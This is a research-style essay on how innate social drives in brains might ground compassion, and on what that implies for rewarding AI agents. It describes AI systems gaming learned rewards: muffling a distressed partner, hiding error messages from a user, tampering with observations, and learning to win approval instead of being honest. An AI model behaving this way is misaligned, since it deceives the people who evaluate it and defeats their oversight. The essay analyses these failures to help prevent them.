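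Byrnes has changed this part of the theory more than once. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts* relies on overlap between concepts. "My stomach is getting punched" and "his stomach is getting punched" presumably share some neurons, so a predictor trained on the first would respond weakly to the second. Byrnes proposed the lapse of attention to one's own body later, after an intermediate version that he now calls wrong.

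### From a feeling to a reward

The remaining steps are simple. A gate lets the second predictor's output through as a social signal only when the flag is on. A "friend (+) vs enemy (–)" parameter then decides whether the other person's pleasure is good or bad news, and the learner's own momentary arousal scales the result according to how much seems to be at stake. The whole proposal fits into a few lines of pseudocode:

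```
cue = face, voice, gait or touch detector fires

if attention is on the senses:
    train person_predictor:  current concepts -> cue
if attention is on own body:
    train feeling_predictor: body concepts -> own pleasure (+) or displeasure (-)

flag = cue or person_predictor(current concepts)
if flag:
    turn attention to the person and away from own body
    feeling = feeling_predictor(body concepts)      # no training here
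    reward  = reward + arousal * friend_or_enemy * feeling
```

If a friend (+0.8) seems unhappy (−0.5) and your arousal is 0.5, the circuit adds −0.2 to your reward. The same unhappiness in an enemy (−0.8) adds +0.2, which is schadenfreude. If the friend is also your boss and your arousal is 1, the penalty doubles to −0.4. Byrnes leaves the calculation of the friend-or-enemy parameter mostly to other instincts. He guesses that a person's value moves towards "friend" when good things happen around them, such as when they bring you food.

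Byrnes argues that the same circuit makes people want to be admired. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact with you or says hello, and that person is usually thinking about you at the time. You are therefore rewarded most when other people enjoy your company. If this is right, people with generally low arousal should care more about status relative to compassion, because only direct attention from others is strong enough to set off their circuit. Researchers could test this, but Byrnes says he hasn't checked it and doesn't consider it a strong prediction.

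His confidence falls as the proposal goes on:

| Part | Byrnes's confidence | Where in the brain he would look |
|---|---|---|
| Innate cues for conspecifics, and the flag | "Rock-solid" | Superior colliculus for visual cues; medial preoptic hypothalamus for the flag |
| Short-term predictors | "Rock-solid" | Mostly amygdala, lateral septum and part of the nucleus accumbens |
| Control of attention and learning rate | Feels "pretty good" about it | Several pathways, probably including acetylcholine |
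| Reading another's feelings | Feels "pretty good" about it | Medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex for the second predictor |
| Circuit for compassion and spite | New, speculative and "oversimplified at best" | Probably medial hypothalamus for the friend-or-enemy parameter |

The confidence ratings apply to the algorithm, and Byrnes presents most of the locations as guesses. The ratings also depend on the assumption that the cortex learns from scratch, which other researchers dispute.

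### Imprinting in chicks

Filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird becomes attached to a parent, is a simpler case because the bird only has to recognise its mother, not how she feels. Goslings normally follow their mother, but without her they may follow a boot or a box. Byrnes uses this as an exercise in the same *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* post. In his sketch, a detector in the optic tectum, the bird's counterpart of the superior colliculus, responds to anything roughly like a mother. From 13 to 16 hours after hatching, it trains a predictor to respond to whatever is in view. After that, the error signal is permanently zero, and the predictor's output rewards the gosling for staying close to the object. He finds the sketch plausible but warns that he hasn't read the literature deeply.

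Most of that literature is about domestic chicks, and it supports the division between a crude innate cue and a learned target. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the experiments. Chicks with no visual experience are drawn to a stuffed jungle fowl, mainly because of its head and neck. The attraction is crude enough that they also approach a stuffed duck or a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. It appears only after mild stimulation, such as being picked up and put in a running wheel.

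Learning about a particular object depends on a small forebrain region, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM). If experimenters remove it on both sides before training, chicks don't imprint. But they still prefer hen-like objects, so the innate attraction must depend on something outside the IMM. According to the standard "two-process" theory, the attraction brings the chick close to a suitable animal, and the chick then learns what that animal looks like.

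Imprinting is fast. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, illuminated red box can produce a preference for it that lasts at least two days. The learning can also be abstract. Ducklings that had imprinted on a pair of objects with the same shape later preferred an unfamiliar pair with matching shapes to an unfamiliar pair with different shapes. Their innate drive to follow had therefore become attached to a relation between objects, which a fixed template of the mother's appearance would not explain.

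Byrnes's sketch fits the experiments less well in detail. In his version, the detector labels certain views as the mother, and the predictor learns from those labels. In the two-process theory, the detector only has to get the chick to approach and look, and the chick then learns what the mother looks like through exposure. One experiment in McCabe's review favours the two-process theory. Researchers stimulated the chicks' IMM electrically for five hours, at either 1.5 or 4.5 bursts per second. When later given a choice between two flashing lights, the chicks approached the one that flashed at the rate they had received. The pulses contained nothing hen-like for a detector to respond to, so IMM activity seems to be enough to create a target without a label from an innate cue. Byrnes could reply that the stimulation bypassed the normal training signal, and the experiment doesn't rule that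 out.

The detector's location is also uncertain. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (McCabe, 2019) describes a comparison of chicks that preferred an intact model hen with chicks that preferred a scrambled one. A marker of recent neural activity in the tectum did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is weak evidence against Byrnes's choice of location, because the detector might have been equally active in both groups, but it doesn't support his choice either.

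The timing is wrong too. The sensitive period in chicks usually lasts for days, with a lot of variation, and imprinting itself helps to end it, because an imprinted chick avoids unfamiliar objects and so has little chance to learn about them. The capacity to learn remains. In an experiment by Eric Salzen and Cornelius Meyer, chicks imprinted on a green or a blue ball and then spent a long time with the other one, and their preference reversed. In later work by other researchers, chicks tended to drift back to their first attachment, but McCabe also reports that chicks can go on to imprint on a third object. Updating therefore slows down without stopping for good. (Whether it ought to stop is a separate matter, since mothers and concepts both change.)

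The neurons involved are also less stable than we would expect of a simple predictor. McCabe reports that the number of IMM neurons responding to the training object rises, falls, and rises again to about three times its original level a day after training. Sleep during this time affects how strongly chicks prefer the object. Chicks that could rest in the first several hours after training later directed 84.8 per cent of their approach towards the familiar object, compared with 56.2 per cent for chicks that were disturbed first and rested later, which is close to the 50 per cent that indicates no preference. Whatever links the IMM to the drive to follow has to work even though neurons start and stop responding to the object during that day.

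### How much is built in

Imprinting shows that a brain can attach an innate drive to something learned, but it doesn't show how much the brain has to learn. Byrnes places innate social cues in the brainstem and hypothalamus and assumes that the cortex starts with none. Several recent findings suggest that the division is less strict than that.

*Face detection mechanisms* (Kobylkov and Vallortigara, 2024) reviews evidence that human babies prefer face-like patterns within minutes of birth. Scalp recordings from babies one to four days old show an electrical response to such patterns that seems to come partly from the cortex. Kobylkov and Vallortigara also helped record single neurons in chicks that had never seen a face. In a forebrain area that biologists often compare to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, some neurons responded strongly to three blobs arranged like two eyes and a beak, and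 much less when the pattern was upside down.

Morandi-Raikova, Zanon and Vallortigara (2026), in *The naive brain detects face-to-face biological motion*, looked for something more complex in the same area. Eighteen newly hatched female chicks watched moving dots that traced the outlines of two walking hens, which were face to face for half of the chicks and back to back for the rest. On the right side of the brain, the area was more active in the face-to-face group, although the difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). The septum and an amygdala nucleus, which belong to an older network for social behaviour, showed no detectable difference. If the result holds up in larger samples, then even before a chick has seen any animals, its forebrain distinguishes two that may be interacting from two that aren't. *Neural selectivity for social interactions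 in the infant brain* raises the possibility that humans have a similar built-in template.

Byrnes can accept some of this, because a forebrain neuron may respond to faces only when a detector deeper in the brain drives it. Kobylkov and Vallortigara think they see hints of this in their own recordings, where information about faces appeared very soon after the picture did. *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* (Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues, 2019) found that a stuffed hen activated part of the amygdala in visually naive chicks, and the same explanation may work there. Byrnes counts the amygdala among the areas that learn from scratch, but such an area can still receive innate signals from the start.

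Findings in monkeys are harder to reconcile with Byrnes's proposal. In *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and colleagues (2023) found that within 50 milliseconds, neurons in this part of the brainstem respond more strongly to faces than to other objects, well before the face areas of the cortex do. Their activity distinguished faces from other objects with about 80 per cent accuracy. These neurons look like the sort of detector Byrnes needs, but their visual responses almost disappeared when the researchers shut down the main relay from the eye to the cortex. The detector therefore depends on signals that pass through early visual cortex, and the recordings don't show whether the preference was there from birth.

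In a follow-up, *Neuronal processing of facial expressions in the primate superior colliculus*, Yu, Katz and Krauzlis (2026) identified two largely separate groups of neurons in the superior colliculus. One quickly shows a preference for threatening faces, and the other shows a preference for fearful faces after a delay. If such preferences are innate, a brainstem circuit could get some information about another person's feelings directly from their face. Sympathy for a frightened person whose face is visible would then not need a predictor trained on one's own fear.

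There is also a middle position between fixed social concepts and Byrnes's blank cortex. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* suggests that evolution may have supplied many specific cost functions (measures of error that learning reduces) to train different parts of the cortex. The genome would then influence which concepts a child forms as well as which ones trigger a reaction. None of these possibilities fully solves the grounding problem, since even an excellent built-in face detector can't respond to news of an absent friend's accident.

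### Whether ordinary learning is enough

Other researchers think the brain needs less built-in social machinery than this. Kobylkov and Vallortigara discuss one account in which the face areas of the monkey cortex arise from general visual learning. Monkeys look straight at faces, so images of faces fall on the centre of the retina, and the part of the cortex that handles central vision becomes tuned to them. In support of this account, monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop the usual face areas and showed no particular interest in faces. Kobylkov and Vallortigara reply that such long deprivation may itself cause abnormal development, and that brain scans could miss a small number of scattered face neurons.

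Byrnes thinks learning explains only part of why people value each other's company and approval. Parents bring food and warmth, so a baby with no social instincts would soon learn to value their presence and approval, just as people learn to value sweaters and computers. But children crave admiration from a very early age, often when it brings them nothing else. An adult would be more thrilled by admiration from Tom Hanks than from an obscure official who could do far more for their career. The desire also seems to exist in all cultures and to be almost absent in some psychopaths, which Byrnes takes as a sign of an innate drive that varies in strength.

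These everyday observations don't settle the matter, because learned values often outlast the rewards that created them. A child who has learned that approval usually leads to good things may go on wanting it when it leads to nothing. Imprinting is better evidence for at least one special social drive, though a much simpler one than compassion. A chick will become attached to a rotating box just by being exposed to it, so food can't be the reason.

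Byrnes used to give envy as his main example of a social instinct, but he now suspects that it isn't one. In the simpler explanation, seeing another child with a juice box makes juice vivid and desirable, and a child who can't have any gets frustrated. An empty shop shelf can cause the same frustration with nobody to envy. If he is right, the envy term that Hughes and colleagues gave their agents may not correspond to any innate social drive.

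He also cites experiments in which rats chose the arm of a maze that benefited another rat, and freed trapped rats if they were on friendly terms with them. He points out that neither result requires his circuit. Rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats could find the sound itself rewarding. An innate response to the squeak would then explain the behavior, even if the rat had no concept of the other's feelings.

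### Social circuits in the hypothalamus

The best direct evidence for innate social circuits comes from mice. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, separated adult female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent with its companion once reunited, and an hour together was enough to make up for five days apart. The need for company therefore builds up and subsides much as hunger does.

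The researchers found two groups of neurons behind this in the medial preoptic nucleus of the hypothalamus. One group is active when the mouse is alone and falls quiet as soon as a companion arrives, and the other does the reverse. When the researchers used light to switch on the isolation neurons in mice that already had company, the mice sought more contact. The mice also avoided the chamber where this happened, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. Switching off the same neurons in isolated mice weakened the rebound. These interventions show that the neurons help cause the behaviour.

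The cue that satisfies the need appears very simple. Liu and colleagues report that mice require touch to assess the presence of others, and that mice of a strain that goes blind had as strong a rebound as related mice with restored sight. This fits the idea of an innate cue that works on raw sensation.

*Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025) reports less consistent results for neurons in the same region. Temporarily silencing them in isolated females reduced social investigation, ultrasonic calls and mounting, but killing them reduced only mounting. Other circuits may take over when the loss is permanent, in which case no single group of cells is necessary for seeking company.

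The neurons that Liu and colleagues found to be active during reunion are an obvious candidate for Byrnes's conspecific flag, which he guessed might be in this part of the hypothalamus, but they don't match his description very well. They responded much more to reunion than to several other situations, including meeting a strange female or a pup, whereas a general flag should come on for any mouse. Byrnes suggests searching more systematically, by starting from a known detector, such as one for faces, and studying the cells it connects to one group at a time. Finding the flag still wouldn't test the most original part of his theory, and neither mouse study tested it, because neither varied how the other mouse felt. To test it, researchers would have to find a predictor that responds to an animal's own pain, and then show that it also responds when the animal merely learns that a companion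 is in pain.

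## Which errors each kind of reward can correct

Suppose such a predictor exists and usually estimates a companion's feelings well. A simulation that skips it and reads the companion's pain from the program can still lead the agent to learn different behaviour, even though the two rewards agree almost all the time. Training favours actions that bring more reward, so if some action makes the predictor underestimate the companion's pain, an agent that relies on the predictor is rewarded for taking it.

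### The two rewards side by side

Let $s$ be the true state after the agent has acted, $d(s)$ the partner's distress in that state, and $k(a)$ the cost of the action. Let $o$ be everything the agent has observed so far, $\varphi(o)$ its world model's activity (earlier $z_t$), and $g$ the attached predictor (earlier $h$). With the strength of the drive set to 1, the two rewards are

$$r_{\text{true}} = -d(s) - k(a), \qquad r_{\text{read}} = -g(\varphi(o)) - k(a)$$

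With the reading error written as $e = g(\varphi(o)) - d(s)$, this means that $r_{\text{read}} = r_{\text{true}} - e$. Adding up the rewards over an episode and averaging over what happens when the agent follows policy $\pi$ gives

$$J_{\text{read}}(\pi) = J_{\text{true}}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t e_t\Big]$$

An agent trained on the learned reading can improve its score by making its partner better off or by getting into situations where the reading is too low, and the learning algorithm reinforces both. The true-state reward has no error term, because the program supplies $d(s)$ directly at every training step.

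Both agents can still be mistaken about their partner. Suppose each has come to expect that a quiet partner is well, and each walks away from one that is lying injured and silent. The agent with the true-state reward still gets the full penalty. After enough such episodes, it can learn that leaving quiet partners tends to bring a penalty, and start checking on them. The agent with the learned reading gets almost no penalty, because its reward comes from the same mistaken estimate. Its reward therefore won't correct the mistake, though its world model might, since that part of the agent learns by predicting what it will see and hear.

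### HELP and MUFFLE

Suppose the partner is injured and crying, and distress carries a penalty of 1. The agent can do nothing, HELP, or MUFFLE the partner. HELP ends the distress and carries a penalty of 0.20. MUFFLE only silences the cry and carries a penalty of 0.05. The agent's learned reading of distress is 0.95 when there is a cry and 0.05 when there isn't.

| Action | Distress afterwards | Learned reading | Reading error | True-state reward | Reward from the learned reading |
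|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELP | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 | −0.25 |
| Do nothing | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.95 |
| MUFFLE | 1 | 0.05 | −0.95 | −1.05 | −0.10 |

Under the true-state reward, HELP scores 0.85 higher than MUFFLE. The reading error lowers the reward for HELP by 0.05 and raises the reward for MUFFLE by 0.95, so MUFFLE scores 0.15 higher. An agent that tries all three actions will discover that MUFFLE scores higher than HELP, and further practice will not change that.

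If MUFFLE is unavailable, both rewards favour HELP over doing nothing, by 0.80 and 0.70. A researcher who compared the two rewards in that world would see both agents behave the same way and might conclude that the reading was good enough.

A reward computed from an innate cry detector would fail in the same way. A learned reading can do better without being perfect, because HELP beats MUFFLE once the reading for a muffled partner rises above 0.20. A world model could produce such a reading if it retains information about the injury and represents muffling as leaving it uncured.

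*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the same problem with a human evaluator in place of the learned reading. In its example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. The user sees only the log. If the user trusts a log without errors enough, training on the user's feedback teaches the assistant to hide the error messages.

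Lang and colleagues also proved a general result for observations that are fully determined by the state. Compared with a policy that is truly optimal but doesn't appear to be, a policy that appears optimal but isn't must either make the evaluator overestimate its performance more, or sacrifice some real performance so that the evaluator underestimates it less. MUFFLE is a clear case of overestimation. An agent would sacrifice real performance if it kept working to make a recovered partner smile because its reading for a healthy but quiet partner was slightly too high.

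The comparison with an animal is imperfect because Lang and colleagues assume that the assistant has access to the full state and the evaluator doesn't. An animal uses the same world model to plan and to supply what its drive reads. So an animal that knows it has only muffled its companion may still feel bad, if its drive responds to that knowledge.

### Why a reading can look accurate before training

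Testing the reading in advance may not reveal the problem. Suppose the reading is off by 0.95 for muffled partners and by 0.05 for all others, and only one partner in a hundred was muffled in the experience used to test it. The average size of the error is then about 0.06. Once the agent has learned to muffle every injured partner, the error for those partners is 0.95, although the reading hasn't changed.

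In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy, but that for any fixed level of error there are realistic sets of data for which the guarantee fails. It fails when a bad behaviour is rare in the data, because the learned reward can then be badly wrong about that behaviour and still have a low average error. In a summary of the paper, Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better.

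An earlier experiment shows this failure in practice. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained simulated robots either on a task's true reward or on a reward learned from about 52,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts. One task was to scratch an itch on a person's arm. The learned reward gave the better of two unseen attempts the higher score 93 per cent of the time, yet robots trained on it succeeded in 1.3 per cent of trials, against 97 per cent for robots trained on the true reward. The learned reward also scored the failed robots' flailing above real scratching, so the robots had optimized it successfully. In a feeding task, it gave higher scores for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because the spoon approached from the front in nearly all the training examples.

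These robots had no social drive, and the learned reward stayed fixed while they trained. But the experiment is close to the comparison in the table because it used two sources of reward for the same task, and the gap between the two was very large.

### Errors that slow learning and errors that misdirect it

A reading error doesn't do this kind of damage if it is the same on average whatever the agent does, because it then raises or lowers the average reward for every action equally and doesn't change their order. It may still slow learning, because the agent needs more tries to find the best action.

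The direction of the error matters too. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, Lin, Baweja and Held (2019) wanted to train robots on camera images. They describe how other roboticists avoid computing rewards from images by training in a simulator or attaching extra sensors to doors and objects during training, which is the same shortcut that social simulations take. In a simple reaching task, they randomly rewarded some failures and withheld rewards for some successes. The robot arm could still learn when it missed a large share of its deserved rewards, but undeserved rewards quickly ruined its performance. For a social drive, overlooking real distress is like giving an undeserved reward, so by analogy it should harm learning more than imagining distress, which is like withholding a deserved one.

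Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors that depend on what the learner does. They trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and used a program to check the answers. With a perfect checker, the models improved from about 20 per cent correct to 90 per cent. Moderate random errors only delayed this improvement. A checker that rejected every answer in English also only delayed it, because the models found ways around the checker (one switched to Chinese).

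Checkers that accepted wrong answers of a particular kind did lasting damage. One accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and the models stopped improving at a mediocre level. Another accepted any answer containing "python", and the models learned to write code-like text with an invented result, until they got almost no sums right. The checker's error rate at the start didn't predict the outcome. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers a checker accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct answer, the models did worse because training pushed them in one direction.

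They also tried using the perfect checker some of the time. Using it once every ten steps was mostly enough where learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step. The HELP and MUFFLE example has a similar threshold. If the agent received the true-state reward on a fraction $p$ of occasions and couldn't tell which, its average reward would be $-0.25 + 0.05p$ for HELP and $-0.10 - 0.95p$ for MUFFLE. HELP has the higher average when $p$ is above 0.15. Unlike an animal, which has no access to the true state, a simulated agent could easily get that much.

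### What a true-state reward leaves open

A true-state reward doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to care about its partner's distress, because the agent still learns its policy and values from observations, and several goals may fit the training rewards equally well. In a new setting, it may competently pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran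 to the end.

The agent's value function had a similar flaw. It gave high values to the end of the level, with no noticeable difference when a coin was visible. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, even though its value function rated the spot just before the wall highest. The program had computed every reward correctly, but neither part of the agent had learned to value the coin.

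A simulated helper could fail in the same way. If its partner always gets injured in the kitchen, the helper may learn to go to the kitchen when something seems wrong, and go there even when the partner is crying in the garden.

More varied training usually helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem is real but easy to misjudge from raw scores. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the displaced coin in 59 per cent of levels, only 3.5 percentage points above the baseline of 55.5 per cent.

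*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when varied training levels are enough to correct a wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. An agent with the wrong goal loses at most $\alpha$ on average, so training that stops within $\alpha$ of the best possible score may never correct it. In the paper's mazes, ordinary training needed about 1 per cent of levels to be of this kind in one game and about 10 per cent in two others. Searching for levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best achievable score, and training it on those, worked better.

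This remedy depends on a reliable reward in exactly those levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. A true-state reward is reliable there, so a search for bad outcomes would soon find the garden. If the reward instead used the learned reading in the table, the search would miss every muffled partner, because MUFFLE already gets the best achievable score.

Correct rewards may also come too late. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them with one target and then another. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent and depended more on shape than on colour. The values learned for the first target persisted after training on the second. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* reports the related, surprising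 result that training with perfectly labelled outcomes made a model more inclined to game its reward afterwards.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward by how well the agent scores on the reward that trained it. The CoinRun agent scores poorly, whereas the muffling agent scores very well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes similarly distinguishes motives that go wrong because experience has failed to update them (goal misgeneralization) from motives that go wrong because the updates make them worse (specification gaming). More experience in varied settings can therefore help an agent with a true-state reward, but it may teach an agent whose reward relies on a faulty reading to exploit the fault.

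### Three sources of reading error

The expression $g(\varphi(o))$ can go wrong in each of its parts.

1. Wrong attachment. The predictor $g$ may respond to the wrong pattern in the world model, such as "my partner is crying" instead of "my partner is in pain".
2. Later change in the concept. The representation $\varphi$ keeps changing as the agent learns, so a predictor that was once right may stop being right.
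3. The learner's influence on the reading. The agent's actions affect its observations $o$, so it can change the reading without changing the partner's condition.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) discusses the theory of all three. It considers rewards computed from the agent's beliefs, which work only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly. One world model might represent 90 per cent confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the first number is the agent's confidence that its partner is in pain and retraining swaps the two, the agent is still 90 per cent confident, but an unchanged predictor that reads the first number now outputs 0.1.

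The paper illustrates the agent's influence on its observations with a robot that earns reward for the diamonds it sees in a goal area and can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward based on beliefs can remove the incentive to do this, because the robot can know that the pictures are fake. MUFFLE likewise works only because two of the faults occur together. The agent can silence the cry, and its drive is attached to the cry. If the drive were attached to the partner's pain, and the world model tracked that pain, silencing the partner would gain the agent nothing.

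A true-state reward uses no predictor, representation or observation, so none of these errors can enter it, however long the simulation runs. It can still have other faults. For instance, if the program sets a sedated partner's distress to zero, the agent may learn to sedate its partner. The fault would then be in the programmer's definition of distress, not in a misreading of it.

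## When the drive attaches to the wrong concept

Suppose a toddler spends her days with other small children. Whenever one of them cries, an innate detector fires and trains a predictor on whatever her world model is representing at that moment. This includes at least four things the drive could attach to: a person in distress, the sound of crying, a distressed face, and her own discomfort near the crying. As long as the four occur together, a predictor that responds to any one of them makes no errors, and nobody watching her could tell which one it responds to.

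### Four concepts that fit the same experience

In situations that a toddler rarely meets, some of the four concepts apply and others don't. In the table below, the film has sound, and the viewer knows that the actor isn't really upset. The silent sufferer is in the room but has turned away. The doll makes no noise and has a sad painted face. The stranger lives abroad, and the agent has only read about them.

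| Drive attached to | Film of an actor crying | Silent sufferer | Sad-faced doll | Distant stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person in distress | None | Reaction, if the agent has noticed the injury | None | Reaction |
| The sound of crying | Reaction | None | None | None |
| A distressed face | Reaction | None | Reaction | None |
| Own discomfort near crying | Reaction, if the sound is unpleasant | None | None | None |

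Adults don't fit neatly into any row. Many cry at films they know are fiction, and many also feel something when they learn of a stranger's suffering, though usually less than if they saw it. A drive that has attached to several concepts would explain both.

The simple learning rule for short-term predictors produces this kind of mixture. If all four concepts are active with strength 1 whenever the detector fires, the rule raises their connections equally, and learning stops when each reaches 0.25. Any other set of connections that adds up to 1 would fit the toddler's experience just as well. With the equal connections, a silent sufferer triggers a quarter of the full reaction.

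The result is worse if the right concept is still weak during training. A toddler hears crying clearly but may have only a vague idea of another person's distress. If that concept has a strength of 0.2 during training and the other three have a strength of 1, its connection ends up at about 0.07 and each of the others at 0.33. When she is older and understands distress fully, someone who suffers silently will still produce only 0.07 of the reaction, while the sound, the face and the discomfort together produce 0.99. If the concept forms only after the predictor has stopped making errors, it gets no connection, because this rule learns only from errors.

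Similarity between two concepts also doesn't guarantee that a drive will spread from one to the other. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes disputes Beren Millidge's suggestion that empathy needs no specially evolved ability, arguing that brains easily attach different feelings to things that are alike in some ways, such as tofu and feta. A child can likewise learn that her own discomfort and another child's pain are different things, and then care about only one of them.

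Byrnes sees the same ambiguity in plans for AI. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he imagines an AI that finds it rewarding when a person, Hugh, approves of it. Only some of the things Hugh approves of will involve honesty, but all of them will involve Hugh expressing approval. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to learn to come across well to Hugh. This is also easier to learn than honesty because it helps the AI predict how Hugh will react.

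Byrnes had raised a similar problem with an earlier plan of his own. The plan was to let an AI watch videos, find the pattern in the AI that is active when somebody says "human flourishing", and make the AI value whatever that pattern represents. But the pattern might represent a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. He proposed checking when the pattern is active and what it connects to before relying on it, and thought the AI might need some experience in a robot body to learn that the world is real and videos aren't. He thought a goal such as "I am being helpful" would be harder still, since an AI with bad motives could behave just as helpfully while the programmers were looking for the pattern.

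### What could narrow the choice

More varied experience often helps against goal misgeneralization, but it wouldn't fix the toddler's drive, because her training signal comes from a cry detector that is wrong in some unusual cases. In the goal misgeneralization experiments, the program supplied the correct reward in the unusual cases too. When the toddler looks at someone suffering silently, the detector doesn't fire, so the predictor receives 0 as the correct answer and its connection to "person in distress" weakens. When she watches a film, the detector fires and strengthens her reaction to films. With enough varied experience, the predictor becomes very good at predicting the detector, so the drive attaches to the sound of crying, which is the concept that predicts the detector best.

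Several independent cues would help more. Suppose the only cue is a cry detector that fires in 60 per cent of cases of real distress. Across all cases of distress, the concept of crying matches the training signal every time, while the concept of a person in distress is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Now add detectors for distressed faces and for the movements of somebody in pain, each of which also catches 60 per cent of cases, independently of the others. If any of the three can produce the training signal, the signal will be present in about 94 per cent of cases. "Person in distress" is now wrong only 6 per cent of the time, while "crying" is wrong 34 per cent of the time because it misses people detected only by their face or movements. Distress is now the best single predictor of the signal because it causes all three cues.

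This works only if the cues don't all fail together. A film reproduces the cry, the face and the movements at once, so adding more visual and auditory cues won't teach the predictor to ignore films. Touch would be more useful, because nobody can touch the person on the screen. Byrnes lists soft touch as one of the innate signs of another person's presence.

The third possibility is control of attention, which in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* stops a predictor from attaching to a daydream that happens to coincide with a spider. It could also make the drive less likely to attach to the toddler's own discomfort, if the detector turns her attention outwards as she learns. But it can't do much to determine which of the other three concepts the drive attaches to, because they all describe the same crying child.

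### The moral circle

The drive has to respond to the right individuals as well as the right condition. A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose welfare matters to them, and Byrnes worries in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* that an AI with humanlike sympathy might draw its circle in the wrong place. It might leave people out and be as indifferent to them as most people are to bacteria, which he calls a false negative. Or it might include teddy bears and spend resources on their comfort that could have gone to people, which he calls a false positive. He adds that these are "false" only relative to what the designers hoped for.

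One can write the membership of the circle into the reward:

$$r_t = -w\sum_i m_i\,\hat d_{i,t}$$

Here $\hat d_{i,t}$ is the estimated distress of individual $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the drive treats $i$ as somebody who counts and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a household has two people and eight sad-faced dolls. If the drive counts everything with a face and estimates each doll's distress at 0.5, the dolls contribute 4 to the sum, while the people contribute at most 2 even when both are in agony, so small errors about each doll can add up to outweigh the people's distress in the choice of what to do.

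Byrnes thinks the innate cues for other people reliably lead humans to care about their family and not about bacteria. Between these extremes, what people care about varies by person and culture. Some people care about flies and others don't, and someone who thinks of bees as little machines may change their mind after reading an article or after their friends start to care. Whom or what people care about therefore depends on what they have learned and whom they admire, as well as on the innate cues.

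*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes several ways to leave somebody out. The simplest is not to think about them at all. People may also look at somebody without seeing a person, for example because they are concentrating on a deformity rather than the face, or because they think of the other as an automaton. They may see the person as an enemy or as unimportant, or wrongly believe that the person is doing fine. In the formula, this last mistake is an error in $\hat d$, and the failures to notice a person are errors in $m$. Better knowledge of how others feel would correct only the error in $\hat d$.

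*Social drives 1* gives an example of a false positive: Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's language model LaMDA. Byrnes considers this a mistake. He takes no position on whether insects are sentient, but points out that if they aren't, people who campaign for their welfare are wasting their time. Counting the errors in someone's moral circle requires first deciding who belongs in it, and people disagree about that.

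A designer could at least choose the detectors. Byrnes suggests giving an AI ordinary machine-learning classifiers for human faces and speech. He would tune them to people and not animals, reasoning that the AI would then treat animals well to the extent that people want it to. He also suggests that the AI could develop sympathy by watching a lot of videos. This raises the film problem again, because a face classifier also responds to faces on a screen. If the AI sees suffering only on screens during training, that training fits a drive aimed at on-screen suffering as well as it fits one aimed at suffering in general.

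A simulation with a true-state reward provides no evidence about wrong attachment, even if it contains many dolls and recordings, because the programmer has already chosen both $d$ and $m$. That evidence has to come from learners that were not given the target.

### How people recognise their siblings

Natural selection favours animals that help close relatives and avoid mating with them, but no animal can perceive genetic relatedness. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, proposed that humans estimate it from two cues. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, who is almost certainly a sibling. A younger child wasn't there when the older one was born, so they have to rely on how long the two have lived together.

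They argue that nobody could learn these cues from experience alone, because a child would already have to know who is related to whom to find out which cues predict relatedness. Evolution must therefore have specified the cues, so siblings are a good test of what happens when a drive can respond only to signs of its proper target.

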